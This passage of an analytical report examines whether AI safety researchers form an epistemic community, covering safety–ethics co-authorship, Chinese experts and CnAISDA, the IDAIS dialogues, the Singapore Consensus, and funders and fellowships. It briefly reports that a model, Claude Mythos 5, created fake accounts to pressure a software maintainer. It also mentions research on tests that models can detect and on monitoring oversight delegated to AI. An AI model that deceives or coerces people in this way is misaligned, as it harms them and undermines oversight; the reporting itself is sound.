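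Among authors with more than one paper, 51 percent are mixed. If their papers had been picked at random from the collection, about 59 percent of those with two papers would be mixed, and a larger share of those with more. Repeat authors therefore do specialise, though not very strictly.

The appendix to the preprint gives more detail on how easily authors can reach one another:

| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
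|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a given safety author than a given fellow ethics author. By seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is no longer statistically significant. The pattern looks more like a fairly well-connected safety group and a scattered ethics group than two separate camps.

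Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few well-connected authors hold the two fields together. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing with many others, not from the divide between the fields. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero, which they took as a sign of fragility, but it also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

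In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 percent of the bridging to 5 percent of papers, but the table behind this claim counts authors. They repeated the mistake in the version published in 2026.

More seriously, the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many alignment researchers publish. It probably missed many people on the safety side, so the real divide could be wider than the measured one. The study is good evidence that conference authors tend to favor either safety or ethics and to write with people who share their leaning, but much weaker evidence that the two fields depend on a few researchers to connect them.

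### Shared problems

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. They worried that defining the field by existential risk could exclude people who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the risk resist safety measures in general.

Few of the papers were about existential risk. The most common subject was noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that lead a system to make mistakes. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included theoretical work on superintelligence. The search method partly explains this pattern, because it used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", ended in November 2023 and largely omitted preprints. Papers about noisy data are mostly engineering, so the review is better evidence for counting engineers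 as safety researchers than for counting people who study discrimination.

In a second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) dealt with ethics directly, comparing 1,770 papers from AIES and FAccT with 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came from the earlier review and from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and MIRI, so they included many preprints of the kind Roytburg and Miller had left out. One of the study's two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper to up to three categories.

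| | Mostly ethics | Both | Mostly safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | No way to challenge an automated decision; data collected without consent | Systems that nobody can interpret; unreliable benchmarks; weak governance | Tampering with an AI agent's rewards; collusion between agents |
| **Methods** | Involving affected people in the research | Red-teaming; learning human values and preferences | Monitoring a model's written reasoning |

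Ethics and safety researchers often study the same thing for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of a system's decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. The two groups' papers have become more alike in language, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound alike.

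Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the divide. People can attack the other side, ignore it, share a conference with it without really engaging, or set out their disagreements and look for work they can do together. They prefer the last, and recommend starting with shared problems instead of trying to merge the communities or reconcile their philosophies. One example is the joint benchmark proposed by Roytburg and Miller, which ethics and safety researchers could build without agreeing about human extinction. It would test whether a model treats groups of people fairly and also resists jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safeguards.

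They could also finish the test and then lobby for opposite laws, so shared problems and methods would not be enough to make the two groups one epistemic community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not claim that the groups agree about causes or policy, and say that learning how the communities differ would take sociological research. The overlap they found may also partly result from sorting papers by where they were published. A paper about jailbreaks counted as ethics if it appeared at FAccT, even if its authors thought of themselves as safety researchers.

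### Whether long-term risk distracts from present harm

The most bitter part of the dispute is about which harms get attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter that Bengio signed, which called for a pause. Some ethics researchers replied that it focused on speculative dangers and ignored harm the industry was already causing. Gebru has called the talk of extinction a diversion by the same people who fund AI companies. She also attacks the futurist ideologies behind much of AI safety, which she groups under the acronym TESCREAL.

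Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
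- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues think both premises are largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues add that attention is not fixed, though they accept there may be some trade-offs.

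Their evidence is strongest on legislation. They found little sign in 2024 that companies consistently steered discussion towards future risks. That claim is harder to maintain after a year in which Anthropic's chief executive published essays about the pace of frontier AI development. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter that started much of the argument.

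Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat remained just as concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

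This is good evidence about the public, but ethics researchers mostly complain about things that are limited, such as research grants and ministers' time. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that if the total supply of these is fixed, more for safety means less for ethics, but if alarm about extinction makes people take all of AI's effects more seriously, the total may grow enough for both to gain. Häggström cites a study which found that ethics also gained attention and resources in 2023, when warnings about extinction filled the news. But ChatGPT had just increased interest in everything about AI, so nobody can tell how much the warnings contributed.

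Häggström, a mathematician who leans towards the safety side, also found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Safety researchers may be more tolerant, or they may have had less reason to complain because governments were holding summits on AI safety.

The dispute depends on whether the danger is real, so even perfect data on budgets would not end it. If Whittaker is right that the danger is a ghost story, money spent on it is wasted even when ethics funding goes up. But preventing it could be worth some loss to other research if Hinton is right that AI could replace humanity.

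The distinction between present and future harm has become less useful. When Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident as an alignment failure. The model had also mistreated a real person who never agreed to take part in a test, a kind of harm ethics researchers have studied for years.

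## Chinese and other non-Western researchers

Experts can help governments cooperate only if they reach more than one government, as Haas's ozone scientists did. Most of the AI experts described so far work in North America or Western Europe. But many of the leading developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are in China, and an agreement on dangerous AI would achieve little without China. An international epistemic community on AI safety would therefore have to include Chinese researchers.

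### Chinese experts and their ties to the state

Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the nearest Chinese equivalent of Bengio. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter.

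*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Yao and a few others created a Chinese counterpart to the Western institutes. Nearly all the experts involved have some tie to the state, but some are much closer to it than others.

| Group | Examples | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|
| **University scientists** | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua | Party officials generally run the universities |
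| **Policy scholars** | Xue Lan and Fu Ying at Tsinghua | Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet; Fu is a former vice foreign minister |
| **Research institutes** | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing | Mostly government-backed |
| **Companies** | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu | Must file models with the internet regulator before launch |
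| **Concordia AI** | Brian Tse, Kwan Yee Ng | A Beijing organisation outside government |

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of universities and institutes from this list. It launched in Paris in February 2025, after months when rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute. The government avoided choosing between them by making it a coalition. Fu said the association had government support, but it is unclear which ministry provided it.

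In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it used Tsinghua's telephone number and address. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. An analyst who identified experts by employer would therefore find nobody at China's safety institute, although some of the country's best-connected experts lead it.

CnAISDA also does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Other governments had left China out of their network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as an attempt to gain a place among them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI organisation, created by China, will replace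 CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety.

Singer and colleagues think that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the Communist Party probably backed them mainly to get a voice in global discussions. Singer and Guest had already written the AI summit briefing with Xue and Zeng, so they are well placed to judge the experts' sincerity, though they may be biased in their favor.

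### The Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports, and Geoffrey Hinton has also taken part. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the statement from each meeting.

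| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 2023 | Scientists call for global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | AI development needs red lines that nobody should cross |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should cooperate against the risk of misaligned AI |

*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Hinton as a signatory of the second and third. The Venice statement calls AI safety a global public good, a phrase that had already appeared in China in a July 2024 paper. Several Chinese institutions published that paper, and Xue was its lead drafter. This doesn't show who thought of the phrase first, but it suggests that the Chinese members did more than sign a Western text.

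The statements show that some eminent scientists in both countries share a causal belief about AI. They cannot show how common that belief is, because people who dismiss the danger have little reason to attend a meeting of several days about it in Venice. Singer and colleagues describe the CnAISDA group as a minority in Chinese AI policy.

Singapore's government has brought together a larger and more varied group. Its first scientific exchange on AI safety, in April 2025, produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. A second meeting followed in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote up the results with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse,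 because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

The 2026 document has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its priorities on loss of control include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which AISI and Anthropic needed after the Mythos 5 incident. They also include ways for people to check the oversight that companies have handed over to other AI systems.

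The Consensus is better evidence of shared notions of validity than the Dialogues are, because its contributors had to agree on which experiments were worth doing. But Casper and Mindermann say it is "not a policy document", and they favour research that countries can share without becoming much less competitive. Two governments could therefore fund everything on its list while still racing each other to develop AI.

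### How many ties there are

Much of the contact at senior level depends on seven people travelling. Five of the fourteen members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee work at Chinese organisations: Yao, Xue, Zhang, Tse, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xue, Tse, Zeng, and Ng helped to write the summit briefing. Zhang and Zeng advised on the first International AI Safety Report, and Ng helped to write it.

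Co-authorship data cover AI research as a whole better than they cover safety. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott cites Stanford's 2022 AI Index, which found that American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more AI papers than researchers from any other two countries, though most of these papers were probably not about safety. Gabbott adds that US-Chinese collaborations had become less common as relations worsened.

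A count limited to safety papers would be more useful, but it would need careful reading, because some author lists only show who was willing to sign a statement together, even if the co-authors don't otherwise work together. The summit briefing alone would add 125 ties to a co-authorship network, one between each of its five authors at Chinese organisations and each of the other twenty-five. That is as many as if 125 pairs of American and Chinese scientists had each run an experiment together. Yao and Xue also joined Bengio and many others in a 2024 article in *Science*, which warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

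China does have technical researchers who could do such work. Around the start of 2024, Chinese groups were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier model safety, and eleven groups wrote a substantial share of them.

Politics and language keep Chinese and Western researchers apart. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research with China. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42 percent of those of Chinese descent working in the United States felt racially profiled by the government. Gabbott points out that Chinese scholars can often read their Western colleagues' papers, but few Western scholars can read papers written in Chinese.

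China has not always been the side that broke official ties. According to China Daily, it was among more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated or supported the experts behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The United States backed the first report but declined to sign the second, as Bengio confirmed in a remark quoted in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026).

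### Whether "safety" and "control" mean the same thing

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and Chinese officials often mean the security of the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines AI safety standards that took effect in November 2025. The standards require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month, and to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. One set of sample questions treats Taiwan's democratisation as an example.

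China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's good work and recommended nothing. A model that gives this answer is safer by the Chinese standard, but many Western researchers would call the answer an example of the harm they want to prevent.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024, which Singer has cited as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers. Ten of them had also contributed to the standards. China Media Project concludes that "safety" in the pledge probably refers primarily to political security, but the companies could also have meant safety in the sense Western developers use. Chinese scientists have built a benchmark that tests whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and some institutes check whether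 models give advice on making dangerous chemicals.

CnAISDA's founding document allows a more direct comparison, because it exists in both languages. The English version mentions AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese version has an equivalent phrase, so the wording is not there only to please foreigners. There are small differences. The English version calls for early warning thresholds, but the Chinese only for early warnings. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

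"Control" is ambiguous too. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. This assumes that a state with enough control over people also controls their machines, which an alignment researcher would dispute. Yet Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen, wants restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern any alignment researcher would understand.

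The terms therefore seem to match fairly well when scientists write for one another but poorly when a regulator writes for companies. Counting Chinese safety experts by searching for *anquan* will also include many people who work on censorship.

### Who can afford to disagree

Yao's warning in Shanghai shows that a Chinese scientist can publicly predict human extinction and stay in the government's favour. But a general warning puts no burden on the government. Telling it to hold back Chinese companies would be much riskier.

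A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gives some idea of what AI researchers in China can say publicly. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that it went viral in September. Liu wrote that AI would soon match his own programming skill and that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He also broke off a sentence about communism, explaining that it might not get past the censors. He evidently thought it safer to criticise the race than to speculate about the political system. He was most critical of Anthropic, a company Chinese censors would have no reason to protect.

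Western experts also depend on patrons. Companies control what their staff publish, and many researchers outside the companies need grants from a small number of funders. But Western experts who fall out with one patron can go to another, while a Chinese scientist who falls out with the Party has no other party to work for. When Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly explained why, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and kept his job at Anthropic.

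For both groups, statements that suit the speaker's government or employer are weaker evidence than those that don't. We learn little when a Chinese scientist rejects an American proposal to slow down, or when an Anthropic employee supports rules the company already follows. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence. Yao's warning probably falls in between, since China's leaders want both rapid AI development and a reputation for taking its risks seriously.

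### How China received the calls to slow down

The calls to slow down AI in September 2026 were an unclear test of whether Chinese experts shared American experts' fears, because Dario Amodei's essay also proposed measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A Chinese scientist who fully agreed with him about the risks of AI could still have rejected the plan.

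The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). It concluded in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the companies wanted to keep their hold on the market. American critics such as Dave Karpf had noticed much the same conflict of interest. But *Global Times* also quoted Chinese experts who said that no winner of the race could escape AI's risks (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). China published an updated framework for managing those risks that month (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

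In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that trains its own successors.

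A forum in Hong Kong in early December was a better test, because the speakers were experts and had had time to think. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, describes what they said:

- Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry.
- Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, thought evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates.
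- Xue Lan was more cautious, and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

Gong's argument is close to that of Yann LeCun, who also thinks engineers will make AI safe much as they did aircraft. Xue's argument is close to what evaluators found in 2026. So experts don't divide simply by nationality, and neither do governments, since President Trump rejected a slowdown as firmly as Beijing did.

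Some policies have support in both countries. Gong wants companies to be required to report serious incidents, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that California, New York and China already have such rules. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). It is unclear whether the channel is working. Gong says the two sides still have to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

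Bengio has warned that releasing powerful open models could be catastrophic. Fu Ying replied that openness makes problems easier to find, a position that also suits China's developers. But Nora Belrose, one of the American researchers McLean interviewed, also wants open release.

Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders will act on AI safety only if they see it as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand, and offers climate change as a parallel. If Chan is right, Xue can probably do more to persuade Beijing than Amodei can. This roughly matches Haas's account of epistemic communities, in which experts who trust one another each advise their own government.

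### India, Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia

Most countries have no frontier AI company, and their experts seldom attend the meetings that define AI safety. According to CHAI, participants in the first Dialogue came from the United States, China, Britain, Europe and Canada. The 2026 Singapore Consensus drew on a wider range of places, with contributors including Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, Supheakmungkol Sarin of AI Safety Asia, and an official from India's IT ministry. No contributor lists an affiliation with a government or university in Africa or Latin America.

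People often say that researchers in these regions care more about present harms than about losing control of AI, and there is some truth to this. When India announced its safety institute in January 2025, it did not discuss whether advanced AI might be hard to control, but neither did France when it announced its own institute that month. Gabbott expects poorer countries to suffer the worst of AI's harms, including the mistreatment of workers who label training data and the extraction of data from the population by companies. These concerns are real, but Gabbott is a writer in Barcelona, and Indian or Kenyan researchers might rank them differently.

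Some of the most serious risks may also be worse in poorer countries. Casper and Mindermann point out that once a developer releases an open model, people anywhere can download it and remove its safeguards. A cyberattack that a large American hospital could survive might close one with no security staff. Someone who has run a hospital network in Lagos would know more about this danger than most people at the Dialogues.

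Whoever sends the invitations influences which of these subjects come up:

| Who invites | On what terms |
|---|---|
| Singapore's government | Contributors help to choose technical research priorities |
| Governments backing the International AI Safety Report | Each can nominate experts to help review the evidence |
| The United Nations | All 193 member states can take part in its dialogue on AI governance |
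| CnAISDA | Leading AI countries should help others build infrastructure and testing centres |

The UN held the first session of its dialogue in Geneva in the summer of 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The dialogue is the most inclusive of the four, but governments send the delegations, so a researcher whose government isn't interested may still be unable to take part. Singapore shows what a smaller country can do by hosting. Three of the fourteen steering committee members work there, and its digital regulator supplied most of the secretariat.

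Velasco and colleagues propose to formalise the present arrangement by splitting future AI summits into two tracks. In the first, countries with advanced AI, and perhaps the leading companies, would discuss its dangers, set that track's agenda and choose the host. In the second, a wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. This would keep the first track small enough to reach agreements, and Haas's ozone study suggests that persuading the most powerful governments matters most. But an Indian or Nigerian specialist in cyberattacks might then be invited to talk about the benefits of AI while Google DeepMind helped to decide what counts as a danger.

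## Shared funders and training programmes

The International Dialogues on AI Safety get some of their money from the Packard Foundation, a mainstream American charity. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for them, worth $450,000 in all. Most philanthropic money for AI safety, however, comes from donors much closer to the field. The same few funders pay alignment researchers, governance scholars, evaluators and biosecurity specialists, who seldom write papers together. Many of these people have also taken the same courses and held the same fellowships.

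### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

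*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a mid-year digest, compares Coefficient with other funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
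| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | A non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |

Governments also fund some research, but on a smaller scale. Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million, while Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Geoffrey Irving's Resolution, a single new organisation.

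None of these funders publishes a full breakdown of its funding for technical, governance and evaluation work. Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, so technical research probably received at least two-fifths of the $351 million. Governance grants are not in that total. Coefficient's call for governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026 and offered most projects between $200,000 and $2 million a year. Redwood Research, a technical group, will get more than $70 million over two years.

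Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites an analysis of $28 million in technical grants that Open Philanthropy recorded for 2024. The analysis found that 68 percent of that money went to evaluations and benchmarks. The sample covers a sixth of what the funder says it committed that year, so the true share could be quite different.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is easier to examine because it names nearly every recipient. For its 2025 round, twelve evaluators known as recommenders scored the applications, and Tallinn made the final adjustments. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million. Some of the recipients were:

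| Kind of work | Recipient | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and treaty proposals | MIRI | $1,607,000 |
| Governance | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $756,000 |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | $754,000 |
| Policy towards China | Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 |
| Evaluation | METR | $548,000 |
| Training | MATS | $289,000 |
| Fairness | Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell | $170,000 |

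A co-authorship network would show few links between these groups, though one man's money supports them all.

### From an introductory course to a job

Newcomers often start with BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. Most take its course on AGI strategy and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. The courses are free and online, and each takes 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot says on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people. It offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field.

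BlueDot Impact says a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of all 10,000 participants would be 2,500 people, more than twice the roughly 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in the 2025 count. Either far fewer people graduate than start, or the "impactful roles" include many outside AI safety.

By 2024, 123 people from the 2022 alignment course were working more or less full time on AI safety, but many of them would have been doing so without the course. One estimate, based on their survey answers, is that only 20 would not have been working full time on AI safety otherwise.

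Someone with technical skills might go next to ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning for safety research. ARENA (2026) reports that 571 people applied for its session in May and June 2026, and 26 finished. Six of them had safety jobs to go to, all offered before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, two of them as a direct result of the course.

The participants worked in a shared office for AI safety organisations and said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. They heard talks by people from Google DeepMind, AISI, Apollo Research and MATS.

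MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, is the usual next step. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme's largest session so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, according to a working analysis by MATS (2026). A language model rejected the clearly unsuitable applicants and graded the rest. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

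The mentors come from most of the groups that might employ a fellow afterwards, including Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI, GovAI, METR and RAND. MATS offered each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 of computing. The autumn session added a biosecurity track, and MATS (2026) encouraged applications from people who know about cybersecurity, nuclear policy or relations between the United States and China.

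The last step is a job, and MATS says that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10 percent have co-founded safety startups. Some companies also train people themselves. Anthropic has a four-month fellowship, and *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* states that the company hired over 40 percent of the first group.

Personal references matter a great deal at this stage. At the end of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Senior researchers are scarce and have little time to train people, so organisations can't risk hiring the wrong person. An ordinary academic reference doesn't help much, because professors tend to praise all their students.

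When MATS asked its alumni what had helped them, 32 named research skills, while a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference received 75 mentions in total. Most of the 123 respondents were successful alumni, so the survey is better evidence of how people get into the field than of how many fail to.

### Fellowships that put people in government

Policy fellowships provide a similar route into governance. The interviewers for MATS heard that many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how policy is actually made, and that people learn this mainly by working in government, which the fellowships let them do.

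The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in American federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The institute's job notice, *Senior Program Associate*, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says that more than 90 percent went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. It also lists funding for the institute, including $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

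GovAI trains people for similar work. It reports that in 2025 its alumni went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI, among other places. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) describes 15 technologists who will advise House and Senate offices on a broader range of subjects, including data privacy and energy.

Some people object to private donors paying for staff in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who calls Horizon's fellowship a conflict of interest because the fellows might help write AI laws. Horizon replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. At the time, it had nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones.

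That balance makes it unlikely that Horizon is working for one party. But either party could hold the donors' main belief, that advanced AI is an urgent problem. A fellow who shares that belief could make it more prominent in an office without changing how anyone votes. Horizon would not need to screen applicants for the belief, because people who doubt that AI matters much have little reason to apply.

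### How separate groups come to look like one

A Senate adviser and an interpretability researcher who both took BlueDot's first course will have learned the same terms for the same dangers. Ahmed and colleagues list career advice among the things that hold the community together. Mentors also pass on research problems, since fellows usually work on something their mentor already thinks is important. A reference from a mentor at AISI lets staff at METR trust someone they don't know.

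The groups also share people. A MATS alumnus co-founded Apollo Research. Jake Mendel worked at Apollo before joining Coefficient, where he was one of two grantmakers who recommended Redwood's $70 million. He also mentors MATS fellows who work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient, which helps fund MATS.

This arrangement makes people dependent on a few donors. MATS says it could not run its coming programmes or keep essential staff without donations from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A grantee who loses the confidence of those two people could therefore struggle to get funding.

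Shared funders and training programmes make this a cohesive community by Cross's measures. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18 and ARENA accepts an even smaller share, and the people admitted train together and keep meeting afterwards. But Haas requires members to share certain beliefs, and people with the same funder and mentor may not share them.

Two projects can share a funder without having much to do with each other. Suppose an analyst draws a line between any two projects with the same funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement lists 88 projects, so that round alone would add 3,828 lines (88 × 87 ÷ 2), many of them between people who have never met. One would join MIRI, which wants an international ban on the largest training runs, to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that received $777,000.

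The camps that disagree about Anthropic would also look united on a map of the money. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, reports that the company's defenders, many of them close to Open Philanthropy, think only a cautious developer at the frontier can do the necessary research and set an example. (Justen works for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient funds.)

### Does the money shape the conclusions?

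Critics often claim that funding has produced the field's beliefs. The claim could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

| What funders might do | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Choose people who already agree with them | Rejected applicants hold different views from successful ones |
| Lead grantees to change their minds or keep quiet | Views change after a grant, and change more than those of similar people who just missed one |
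| Decide which questions people study | Research topics follow the funders' priorities, even if opinions stay the same |

Funders and training programmes say they choose people who share their aims. ARENA's first criterion is how likely an applicant is to work on AI safety instead of general AI development, and the programme advertises mostly where people already know about the subject. Anthropic looks for fellows who are enthusiastic about reducing catastrophic risks. Coefficient, in its governance call, asked for projects that would help reduce these risks, so a scholar who thinks the risks are imaginary would have had nothing to propose. A charity can reasonably support people who share its purpose, but its grantees' agreement that AI could be catastrophic is then partly a result of how it chose them.

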